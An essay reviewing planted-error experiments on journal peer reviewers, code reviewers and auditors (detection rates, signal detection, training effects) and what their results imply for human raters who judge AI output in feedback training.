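# Planted-error studies of peer review and auditing, and what they imply for people who check AI work

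## What a planted-error study measures

A planted-error study tests people who check other people's work. Experimenters deliberately put flaws into a piece of work, give it to the kind of people who would normally check it, and count how many of the flaws the checkers report. Medical journals have run such studies on their peer reviewers, the outside specialists who read a manuscript and advise the editor whether to print it. Other researchers have run them on programmers reading each other's code, auditors examining accounts, and people doing routine laboratory work. The checkers have often missed most of the errors. These results matter for artificial intelligence because AI companies rely on human raters, who judge a system's answers so that developers can train it or decide whether to use its output. Some of those answers go beyond what the raters know.

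### Why researchers plant errors

In ordinary review, nobody knows how many errors the work contains. An editor who receives a report listing three flaws can't tell whether the manuscript had three or thirty, and so can't work out what share the reviewer missed. Some errors surface later, when readers write in, other laboratories fail to repeat a result, or an audited company goes bankrupt, but the count still leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet.

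Partly for this reason, research on checking has lagged far behind the practice. In *Measuring the quality of editorial peer review*, Jefferson, Wager and Davidoff found little agreement on how to measure what peer review does. They located ten studies that graded peer-reviewed articles, which used a variety of instruments. *Standards in the Face of Uncertainty* (2012), an article in the German medical journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, contrasted the millions of articles peer-reviewed every year with the handful of studies that had looked at whether peer review works.

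Experimenters who plant the errors know how many there are to find. If they put nine major errors into a manuscript and a reviewer reports three, the detection rate (the share of the errors present that a checker reports) is one third, and the other six are misses.

### How a study runs

The experimenters first need work that is sound, or close to it, because errors already in the text would confuse the count. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), a trial at the British general medical journal *BMJ*, Schroter, Black and colleagues used three published papers on ways of organising clinical work. They removed the original authors' names and changed the titles and any mention of place. They also chose topics that matter in every branch of health care, such as medical records, so that no reviewer would be outside their field.

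They then put nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. Other experimenters have tied their errors to a published standard, which leaves less room for argument over whether a planted error really is one. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers put ten errors into each of five published neurology papers by breaking reporting guidelines, which list what a proper account of a study must contain.

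The experimenters must then decide what to tell the checkers when they send out the manuscript. Schroter and colleagues used a declared test. They sent the papers in roughly the usual style, with the usual guidance, but told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study. An earlier *BMJ* experiment was a blind test, in which the checkers do not know that anyone is testing them. Martyn (2011) describes it in *Peer review* through an imaginary conversation between an editor and Socrates. The editors put eight errors into a paper they had accepted but not yet printed, then sent it to about 400 reviewers. When the editors later told the reviewers about the test, a few felt tricked and wrote angry letters.

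A declared test avoids the angry letters, but it may change how reviewers behave. Schroter and colleagues thought that reviewers who knew they were being studied might try harder, or might take less trouble because the paper would not be published. Some of their reviewers found the original articles through bibliographic searches. Of these, some assumed that a published paper must be good, while others guessed that someone had corrupted it, so they looked harder.

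The last step is scoring the reviews. In the 2004 trial, two researchers each counted the major errors that a review mentioned, without knowing who had written it or whether that person had received training. Their counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement. Two editors who graded the overall quality of the same reviews reached only 0.65. Counting planted errors is a cruder measure than grading quality, but two people scoring separately agree on it more closely.

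A planted-error study counts the errors a reviewer reports, and reviewers may notice more than they report. Trisha Greenhalgh (2015), a professor of primary care at Oxford, complained about this in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had unknowingly been a reviewer in a *BMJ* experiment. She named three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller list, but nobody asked for it. The study would have counted any planted errors she left out as missed.

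The complaint is fair, and Schroter and colleagues concede that some reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper. But this does not explain the whole shortfall. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Stopping early with enough to condemn the paper cannot explain the errors they missed. A detection rate is therefore best read as a fair measure of what the editor learns and a low estimate of what reviewers notice.

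### Hits, misses and false alarms

A checker can be wrong in two ways, and a detection rate covers only one of them. For any single flaw and any single item of work there are four possible outcomes:

| | Checker reports the flaw | Checker does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **The item has the flaw** | Hit | Miss |
| **The item does not have it** | False alarm | Correct pass |

Psychologists call the last of these a "correct rejection", which is confusing in peer review, where editors reject papers. A flaw's prevalence is the share of items that have it.

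The table comes from signal detection theory, a piece of mathematics that psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. In the theory, every item gives the checker some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed items give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some sound papers look suspicious and some bad ones look fine. The checker sets a level of evidence, the criterion, and reports a flaw only above that level. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in units of their common spread. (Medical statisticians use "sensitivity" for the detection rate itself, which is a different quantity.) *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula:

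d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z of 50% is 0 and z of 16% is about −1.

A hypothetical checker who flags 29% of flawed items and 1% of sound ones has a d′ of about 1.8. If the same person relaxed the criterion until they flagged half of the flawed items, their detection rate would rise from 29% to 50% with no gain in skill. False alarms would rise to about 4%, and d′ would stay the same. Another checker who flags 29% of flawed items and 29% of sound ones has the same detection rate as the first checker originally had, but a d′ of zero, which is no better than chance.

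In experiments where people watch for rare events over long periods, detection falls as time passes. Researchers have usually attributed this to failing attention, but *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) argues that it could equally come from a stricter criterion, meaning that people need more evidence before they report an event. Separating the two explanations requires data on false alarms, and the method fails when there are almost none to begin with.

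Planted-error studies have the same problem. Every paper in the 2004 *BMJ* trial contained errors, so the researchers couldn't measure how often reviewers would have recommended rejecting a sound one. On the first paper after training, trained reviewers reported more of the planted errors than untrained reviewers did, but they also recommended rejection more often. Training may have made them better at spotting errors or just harsher, and the trial's data can't show which. False alarms are also hard to count in a flawed manuscript, because a complaint that isn't on the experimenters' list may be a reviewer's mistake or a real flaw in the original that everyone else missed.

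Flaws are also more common in a study where every item has one than in ordinary work, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

### What a clean report is worth

An editor, or anyone else who relies on a checker, mostly wants to know how likely the work is to contain an error when the checker reports none. Answering that requires the prevalence of errors and the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

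Suppose that 20% of papers have a given major flaw, that reviewers catch 29% of such flaws, and that they never raise a false alarm. The 29% is roughly what reviewers managed on the first paper of the *BMJ* trial, but the 20% is an assumption. Out of 1,000 papers, 200 have the flaw, and reviewers catch it in 58 and miss it in 142. The 800 sound papers all pass, so 942 papers get a clean report, and 142 of those have the flaw. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a paper has the flaw from 20% to about 15%.

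In general, with prevalence p, detection rate h and false alarm rate f:

chance of the flaw after a clean report = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

False alarms make a clean report less informative, because fewer sound papers pass. If reviewers wrongly flagged 10% of sound papers, the 15% chance of an error in a passed paper would rise to 16.5%. If they flagged 29%, the editor would learn nothing from a clean report. With a 90% detection rate and no false alarms, the chance would fall to about 2.4%.

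If two reviewers miss errors independently and both send clean reports, the chance that the flaw is present falls to about 11%. The real chance is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one trained reader to see is likely to be hard for the next. If both reviewers always miss the same errors, the second clean report doesn't lower the chance at all.

All of this concerns reports that don't mention the flaw. In the example, a report that names the flaw is conclusive, because the reviewers never raise it wrongly. Review that catches 29% of serious errors can be well worth having and still be a poor reason to trust the work that passes.

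### The people who rate AI output

Raters of AI output range from gig workers on simple tasks to specialists. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes Alice Chiao, a physician who once taught emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades chatbots' medical answers through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor's chief executive says its network has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the standard method for training models on raters' judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters rank several answers from a language model. Developers use the rankings to build a reward model, which can score any answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.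 Some developers train directly on the raters' preferences, without a reward model, and some use AI systems for part of the rating.

A miss therefore does more harm here than in a journal. When a rater approves a flawed answer, training pushes the system towards more answers like it, while the flaws that raters notice become rarer, so the remaining errors are increasingly those that are hard to see. Even experts may not be able to keep up with the systems they judge. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models, said he wrote problems that he was convinced no model would solve for two years and got the answer in half an hour. Other tasks span several specialities, so no single expert can judge the whole, a problem that *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) takes as its starting point. Researchers call the general problem of supervising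 a system more capable than its supervisors *scalable oversight*. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) stresses that raters may mark down correct answers they cannot follow. This is a false alarm, while approving a wrong answer that reads well is a miss. Raters can also disagree badly within their own field. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who judged how AI answers about mental health handled boundaries had an intraclass correlation of 0.087, compared with 0.91 for the *BMJ* scorers, who had a list of known errors to look for. The *BMJ* researchers had also picked papers that every reviewer ought to be able to judge, whereas raters have no guarantee that they can judge the answers they are given.

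### The kinds of evidence and their weak points

Planted errors in manuscripts give the most direct evidence on peer review, but the detection rate depends on how hard the experimenters made the errors to find. Studies that plant defects in program code have the same limitation, and they also differ from ordinary programming work when reviewers may read the code but not run it. An auditor in an experiment typically works from a written case and has no client to question. Experiments on rare targets give the clearest numbers on prevalence, but spotting an object in an image is very different from following an argument. Blind tests hidden in routine work come closest to real conditions, but the organisations willing to run them may be unlike the rest.

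Other evidence starts from real failures. Statistics on how frauds come to light cover only frauds that somebody discovered. The case reports on the investment manager Bernard Madoff, the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard describe in detail how checks failed, but no matching reports exist on frauds that the checks stopped. Comparisons with errors that survived review depend on which errors later readers happened to find.

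Gains measured in trials of remedies such as checklists and incentives may not last. In the 2004 *BMJ* trial, the benefit of training was no longer apparent after six months. Experiments with people checking AI output are the most relevant to raters, but they go out of date fastest because the systems keep changing. Planted-error tests of automated reviewers, AI systems that do the checking themselves, do not establish whether a system that finds planted errors would also find naturally occurring ones.

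## Planted errors in manuscripts sent to journal reviewers

Most experiments on journal reviewers come from a few medical journals whose editors were willing to test their own reviewers. In the three main experiments that counted missed errors, reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

### Invented papers

An experimenter can write a flawed paper from scratch or add errors to a good one. Nylenna and colleagues (1994) wrote two fictitious manuscripts with methodological flaws and sent them to Scandinavian referees. They mainly wanted to know whether a manuscript's language and a referee's background affect the review, so their study is more informative about what influences reviewers than about how many errors they miss.

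Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, used an invented paper to count the misses. It described a trial in which propranolol, a heart drug, supposedly relieved acute migraine when doctors injected it into a vein. The researchers wrote ten major and 13 minor errors into the paper and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They got 203 reviews back. All but four of the reviewers advised the editor what to do with the paper, and the share of errors they had found varied with the advice:

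| Advice to the editor | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

On average, the 199 reviewers found about 34% of the major errors. The paper's conclusions did not follow from its results, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* (Lippert, Callaham and Lo, 2011) cites the 68% figure as a reason for caution about what reviewers can do.

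The reviewers who wanted to accept the paper had found about one in six of its major errors. This is partly to be expected, because reviewers who find more errors are more likely to reject a paper. The same selection occurs at real journals and wherever else people act on approvals. An editor who publishes what reviewers approve, or an AI developer who trains a system on answers that raters approve, relies most on the checkers who found the fewest errors.

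Some reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial looked up the original paper, which is impossible when the paper is invented. But an invented paper may be unlike anything a journal would normally receive, because the experimenters choose every detail. Planting errors in a paper the journal has already accepted reduces this problem, and the *BMJ* did this in the same period.

### The *BMJ* paper with eight weaknesses

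In the *BMJ* experiment that drew angry letters, Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses in an accepted paper to test two popular reforms (*Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, 1998). One was to hide the authors' names, so that reviewers would not defer to famous people or mark down unknown ones. The other was to make reviewers sign their reports, on the theory that people take more care when their name is attached.

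The researchers randomly assigned 420 reviewers to five groups. Four groups were told they were in a study, and each had a different combination of hidden or visible author names and signed or unsigned reports. The fifth group was not told, and its members reviewed the paper in the journal's usual way, with the authors named and the reports anonymous.

Just over half of the reviewers (221) sent a report. On average, they commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Richard Smith (1997), then editor of the *BMJ*, reports in *Peer review: reform or revolution?* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, with no statistically significant differences, so neither reform helped reviewers find errors.

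The fifth group is the most relevant to whether declared tests give misleading results, but Godlee and colleagues report its average only in combination with that of the fourth group, which differed only in knowing about the study. The combined average was 1.9, in the middle of the range. If the unaware reviewers had done much worse than the others, the fourth group would have had to do unusually well to produce that average. A large effect of being watched is therefore unlikely, but the combined average can't rule out a modest one.

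Hiding the authors' names did not change how many errors reviewers found, but reviewers who didn't know the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (an odds ratio of 0.5). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.3 to 1.0. A ratio of 1.0 would mean no difference, so the result is borderline. It is still a first hint that reviewers' recommendations can change even when the number of errors they find does not.

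### Three papers with nine major errors each

The *BMJ* trial of reviewer training, with 607 reviewers, is the largest of these experiments and the only one that tested the same people repeatedly. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article on academic publishing, between 418 and 522 of the reviewers reviewed each of the three papers. Schroter and colleagues report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which are detection rates of 29%, 30% and 33%.

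Reviewers varied widely around these averages. On the first paper, the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the counts were, was 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had been equally likely to find any given error, and each find had been independent of the others, it could not have exceeded about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore much better than others, or more diligent, or wrote more down. An editor who picks a poor reviewer can get a review that catches well under 29% of the errors.

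The journal's whole pool of reviewers may also find errors at lower rates than the published ones. The researchers considered 1,256 reviewers, and fewer than half joined the trial. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, against 2.67 for those who carried on, so the later averages leave out many of the weaker reviewers. This self-selection distorts the results less than it would in an opinion poll, because journals also get reports only from people who agree to write them.

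Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. In a randomised trial, chance alone should decide which patients get the treatment. If somebody can predict or influence the allocation, the healthier patients may end up in one group, and that may explain any difference in outcome. Courses on how to read a trial normally cover this error. Even so, Schroter and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject a paper had noticed it, compared with over 60% of those who did reject.

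Reviewers were worst at catching errors about a study's context, which Schroter and colleagues single out in their warning to editors. One plausible reason is that a reviewer can spot bad randomisation by reading the methods section, but needs knowledge from outside the paper to judge whether the study was needed or how it fits with earlier work. Published research seems to have the same weakness. Smith mentions work presented at a 1997 congress which found that reports of randomised trials often fail to mention previous trials. If this explanation is right, the number of errors reviewers catch depends heavily on which errors the experimenters plant, and a study that planted only errors of context would find a detection rate much lower than 29%.

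### What the training changed

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a trial. Another group got a package in the post, with exercises and a CD-ROM based on the same materials, and the control group got nothing. Schroter and colleagues sent the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later. The average numbers of major errors found, again out of nine, were:

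| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, reviewers who received the package found about one more error than the control group, and those who attended the workshop gained slightly less. Trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors. On a five-point scale of review quality, the package group scored 0.29 higher than the control group, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to an editor. Yet about four in five reviewers in both training groups expected their reviews to improve.

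By the third paper, the groups no longer differed significantly in the number of errors they found, after the researchers adjusted for results on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. The trained groups found more errors in the third paper than in the second, so the results don't quite support the conclusion that the training wore off. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved faster. That group may have benefited from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier for people without training to see. The trial can't separate these explanations because everyone received the papers in the same order. It did not show a lasting benefit from training, but it doesn't rule one out.

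The effect on reviewers' recommendations did last. On the second paper, 92% of the package group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained reviewers, and on the third the figures were 91% and 74%. Rejection was the right advice for papers this bad, so the harsher reviewers in this trial were also more accurate. But the rise in rejections outlasted any clear advantage in finding errors, which adds to the suspicion that the package mainly made reviewers harsher.

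Later reviews of the evidence also suggest that short training helps little, if at all. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the trials had inconsistent results and had lost many participants. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. These findings are compatible, since a reviewer can find an extra error without writing a better report. Journals have also tried reviewer checklists and specialist statistical reviewers.

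### Papers with welcome results

In each round of the experiments described so far, all reviewers saw the same findings. Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested whether a paper's findings affect how carefully reviewers read it. They fabricated two versions of a report of a well-designed randomised trial. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other, but the versions were otherwise identical, including the planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals to one version or the other, and 210 sent reviews.

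Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version reporting no effect and 0.41 in the version reporting a positive result. They recommended publishing the positive version 97.3% of the time and the no-effect version 80.0%. They also scored the positive version's methods higher, 8.24 against 7.53, although the two methods sections were identical.

Because only the result differed between the two versions, the experiment gives good evidence that the result caused the difference in detection, but it doesn't show how. Reviewers may check less carefully when a paper reports a result they hoped for. Or a null result may prompt them to look for what went wrong, in which case the positive version got the usual scrutiny and the null version got more. The planted errors were equally visible in both versions, but reviewers reported about half as many in the positive one. Raters may well do something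 similar when an AI system's answer reaches the conclusion they favour, although this experiment involved surgeons' journals and one invented trial.

Evidence from real submissions is less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* compared the outcomes of submitted manuscripts with positive and negative results. After adjusting for study quality and other characteristics, it found that the odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for positive results, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the interval is compatible with both no bias and a considerable one. Editors also make the final decision, and they may offset some of their reviewers' enthusiasm for positive results. The study didn't count the errors reviewers found, so it can't contradict Emerson and colleagues on that point.

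### Whether reviewers saw more than they listed

Greenhalgh raised the most serious objection to all these counts, which is that reviewers notice more than they list. She was sure that many other reviewers had, like her, recommended rejection in a quick paragraph and gone back to their day jobs. Her letter refers to a paper with eight deliberate errors, which matches Godlee's trial. She also complained more broadly that the *BMJ* treated reviewing as a technical job of spotting errors rather than a scholarly one of interpretation and judgement.

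In the training trial, reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did, which early stopping can't explain. The migraine experiment shows the same pattern, with the lowest counts among reviewers who wanted to accept the paper. This comparison doesn't rule out early stopping, though, because reviewers who rejected a paper may have found more errors than the others and still not reported them all.

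Stopping could have raised the true detection rate in the migraine experiment to about 70% at most, instead of the measured 34%. That assumes all 117 reviewers who recommended rejection saw all ten major errors but stopped before listing them all, while the other 82 saw only the 27% or so that they reported on average. Some of the 67 who asked for revision may also have held things back, but they had less excuse, because authors can't fix problems that nobody mentions to them. The true rate is probably much nearer to 34%. A reviewer who listed four major errors may well have noticed a fifth, but it is hard to believe that most had noticed six more.

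Other results also suggest that reviewers missed errors for reasons other than stopping at a fatal flaw. In Godlee's trial, 16% of reviewers commented on none of the planted weaknesses, so they can't have stopped after listing a few of them, though some may have condemned the paper for a flaw that wasn't on the editors' list. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviews in the training trial took an average of 117 minutes with training and 109 without, which is too long for a quick paragraph. The times varied a lot, though, so some reviewers certainly did write one. In the experiment by Emerson and colleagues, most reviewers recommended publication while reporting less than one error on average, so stopping at a fatal flaw can't account for much of what they missed.

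Greenhalgh's broader complaint is about whether error counts measure the right thing, which makes it harder to answer with those counts. Some evidence comes from *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors grade every review on a five-point scale. Lippert and colleagues found that those grades correlated at 0.53 with a reviewer's ability to find deliberate errors in a test manuscript, so the two measures share about 28% of their variation. Editors evidently value something associated with finding errors, but they also value much else. A reviewer who finds few errors may therefore still write a useful review.

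### Finding errors and giving the right advice

A defender of peer review could also argue that editors mainly need a verdict, and that one fatal flaw is enough to reach one. The reviewers' recommendations do look better than their error counts. In the migraine experiment, reviewers found about a third of the major errors, but 59% recommended rejection. In the training trial, 70% of the reviewers who went on to a later paper recommended rejecting the first one, as did 58% of those who dropped out. If two reviewers each have a 59% chance of recommending rejection and judge independently, at least one will recommend it about five times in six.

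Part of this success comes from how bad the papers were. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the *BMJ* would not normally send its reviewers anything so poor. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each of a paper's nine major errors, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%, compared with 29% if the paper has only one such error. Real reviewers are less consistent than this, so 95% is too high, but they are still much less likely to notice a problem when a paper has fewer errors. The verdicts in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how reviewers would treat a paper that was sound except for one serious flaw.

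A verdict also does little to improve papers that reviewers send back for revision. The reviewers who advised revising the migraine paper had found about three of its ten major errors. An author who fixed those three would return a manuscript that looked better but still had seven major errors.

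## Planted defects in program code sent to reviewers

Programmers also check one another's work. In code review, a programmer submits changes to a shared program, and a colleague reads them before the team merges them into the program. The colleague can approve the changes, ask questions or demand corrections. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents now supersede human reviewers, traces the practice to a 1976 paper by Fagan, who proposed a formal six-stage inspection procedure at IBM. Most teams today use a much lighter process.

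*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) cites a survey of 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft, who gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But reviewers mostly write about style, small improvements and what the author meant. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, cite a classification in which only 15% of the changes that result from review affect what the program does. So a reviewer who misses a defect may have been looking for something else.

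### Seven vulnerabilities in a web application

While referees can argue over whether a weakness in a manuscript is an error, experimenters can usually show that a flaw in program code is real by running the program and seeing it do the wrong thing. This gives them a more reliable list of the defects in the code and makes it easier to tell a false alarm from a real flaw that they had overlooked.

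Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities. Depending on the vulnerability, an attacker could slip commands into the program's database queries (SQL injection), run code in other visitors' browsers (cross-site scripting), or use a separate web page to send requests in the name of a logged-in user (cross-site request forgery). No developer found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

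Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. One would expect this if they differed mainly in how much evidence they needed before reporting a vulnerability, but it could also happen if some worked longer and wrote more down.

### A second look after a warning

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) investigated why reviewers miss flaws that are easy to understand. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience in software development. Each person reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers told participants they were looking for ways to improve code review and did not mention security.

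Each participant's code had one of two vulnerabilities, chosen at random. Both came from trusting whatever a user types in:

- In the SQL injection version, the program pasted an employee number straight into a database query. An attacker could type a piece of query language instead of a number and so change what the query did. Textbooks use this attack as a standard example.
- In the other version, employees could buy extra days off, and the program never checked that the number of days was positive. Someone who "bought" a negative number of days would receive money instead of paying it. This trick is no harder to understand, but no well-known example exists, so the reviewer has to think of it.

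After the first review, the researchers explained to the reviewers what a software vulnerability is and asked about their security habits. They then told all the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Vulnerability | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
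| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Negative number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |
| Both groups | 146 | 66 (45%) | 20 (14%) | 60 (41%) |

Reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection in the first review. Braz and colleagues write that they were seven times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The code also contained a bug unrelated to security, and 52% of participants found it. Those who did were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability, so the misses don't seem to come from participants who weren't trying.

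### Not looking and not knowing

A reviewer can miss a flaw because they weren't looking for that sort of flaw, or because they wouldn't have recognised it anyway. The warning roughly separates these explanations, since someone who finds the flaw once they hear that it exists evidently knew enough to find it. Of the 80 people who missed their vulnerability at first, 20 found it after the warning. They were 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number.

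Most of these 20 people's explanations fit this reading. Several said they had been checking for good programming practice or correct results and needed a reminder to think about security. Alberto Bacchelli, one of the researchers, told PortSwigger in *The road to DevSecOps isn't always the smoothest* that developers often miss vulnerabilities they might have known how to detect. In *Less is More* (2022), reviewers given security instructions from the start also found far more vulnerabilities than those who were not.

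The experiment had no group that reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 might have found the flaw just by reading it twice. This was probably uncommon, because nobody found the ordinary bug on the second reading, even though about half of all participants had missed it on the first. But they were thinking about security by then, which suggests that a warning helps people find little beyond what it mentions.

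Three of the late finds were comments about the SQL injection from people who had noticed it the first time but weren't confident enough to report it. This resembles Greenhalgh's complaint that reviewers see more than they list, although the reason here was doubt rather than lack of time.

It is harder to tell why 60 people never found the flaw. Those who missed the SQL injection most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience, and one had not known that such code was a vulnerability. Those who missed the negative number mentioned inattention (10 times) and a focus on other aspects of the code (9) more often than lack of knowledge (6). Another eight comments came from people who had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, which Braz and colleagues suspect is also a sign of weak security knowledge. People may not be good judges of why they missed something, particularly just after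 seeing the answer. The figure of 60 is best treated as an upper limit on how many people lacked the knowledge to find the flaw.

A reminder takes almost no effort and can get reviewers to look for security flaws, but it can't supply missing knowledge. The warning in this experiment was also stronger than a real reminder could be, because it was always true. A reviewer told to look for security flaws in every change, when most changes have none, has less reason to keep looking. For AI raters working outside their own field, the result for the negative number is more worrying. Two thirds of the people shown that defect never found it, although the code was short and they knew something was wrong with it.

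### Reading code and running it

The reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment could only read the code. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; published in a journal in 1987) tested reading code against running it. The 74 participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. Each worked on three short programs, using a different method on each.

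Code readers worked out piece by piece what the program did, then compared this with the specification, the written account of what it should do. Functional testers, who did not see the code, designed inputs from the specification, ran the program and checked the results. Structural testers read the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once. Only afterwards did they receive the specification to compare with the output.

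The four programs in the study had 34 faults. At least 19 were mistakes programmers had made while writing the programs, and the experimenters planted some of the others. The objection that planted errors are artificial therefore applies less to this study than to most.

| Method | Faults found, all participants | Faults found per program, professionals | Faults found per hour, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
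| Code reading | 54% | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Functional testing | 55% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Structural testing | 41% | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Participants found about half of the faults overall. That is a higher rate than in the *BMJ* training trial, but the faults may have been easier to find.

NASA's summary, *A comparison of software verification techniques*, concludes that code reading finds the most errors at the lowest cost. This holds for the professionals, even though the code had no explanatory comments, which would probably have helped the readers. But reading did no better than functional testing in one student group, and in the other the three methods did not differ significantly. An earlier experiment by Hetzel had found reading inferior. I would trust the weaker conclusion that careful reading can compete with testing.

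People who run a program don't always notice its faults. The testers' inputs made about 68% of the faults visible in the output, but the testers reported only 70% of those, even though they had the wrong output and the specification in front of them. Experimenters can demonstrate a flaw because they already know which input triggers it, whereas a tester has to find that input and then recognise that the result is wrong.

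The professionals also overestimated how much they had found, believing on average that they had caught 75% of the faults when they had caught 50%. Code readers' estimates tracked their actual detection rates best, with a correlation of 0.79. Functional testers' estimates had no significant correlation with their detection rates, so they were almost no use for judging how many faults were left.

### Experience

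Years of experience helped less than one might expect in all three experiments. In Basili and Selby's study, the most expert professionals, who averaged 15 years in the job, found more faults than their colleagues. But years of professional experience accounted for only about 5% of the variation in faults found (a correlation of 0.22). In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, years of professional programming did not significantly predict who would find the vulnerability in the first review. People who reviewed code often, or who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own, did better. Practice at the particular kind of checking may matter more than years of experience, although people who review often may also differ from others in other ways.

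### Recent experiments with AI tools

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted defects, some with the help of a ChatGPT review. With that help they reported more low-severity problems, but no other difference was significant. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes what is apparently the same experiment, and adds that the AI reviews redirected reviewers' attention but did not save them time or make them more confident. Like the warning about vulnerabilities, the AI's comments seem to have helped mainly with the problems they pointed out.

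Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they read four short files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements showed no closer inspection. The researchers chose not to score how many faults people found, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped them find more.

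### What the experiments leave out

Unlike these participants, reviewers at work often know the project, can ask the author what a line is for, and can see automated test results. Braz and colleagues wrote code that belonged to no existing project so that no participant would already know it. They also accept that people may be more attentive when the stakes are higher. But other features of their experiment made the task easier. The change was short and self-contained, and two senior developers had helped to remove other problems from it. The researchers also excluded participants who skipped or skimmed the review. Real changes can be much larger and messier, so it isn't obvious whether the measured rates are too low or too high.

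Reviewers do catch vulnerabilities in practice. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, identified 413 vulnerable changes, and concluded that review can find common types of vulnerability. But records of ordinary review like these can't give a detection rate.

Teams can also assign several reviewers to a change. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites Edmundson and colleagues for the view that finding a vulnerability takes several people, which may make manual review too expensive to be practical. At the first-review rates that Braz and colleagues measured, three independent reviewers would all miss the SQL injection about 4% of the time and the negative number about half the time. Real colleagues are less independent. A second reader may well catch what the first missed through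 inattention, but is much less likely to catch a flaw that nobody on the team has learned to recognise.

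## Experiments that gave auditors planted errors and real frauds

External auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of shareholders, lenders and others who can't inspect the books themselves. They follow published professional standards, and several increasingly senior people review the same work. The people who prepared the accounts may also have arranged them to mislead the auditor, a danger that was absent from the experiments on manuscripts and code.

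### What an audit promises

An audit gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) explains that an audit is therefore not meant to catch every error. Some risk of a material misstatement is acceptable because removing it would cost too much.

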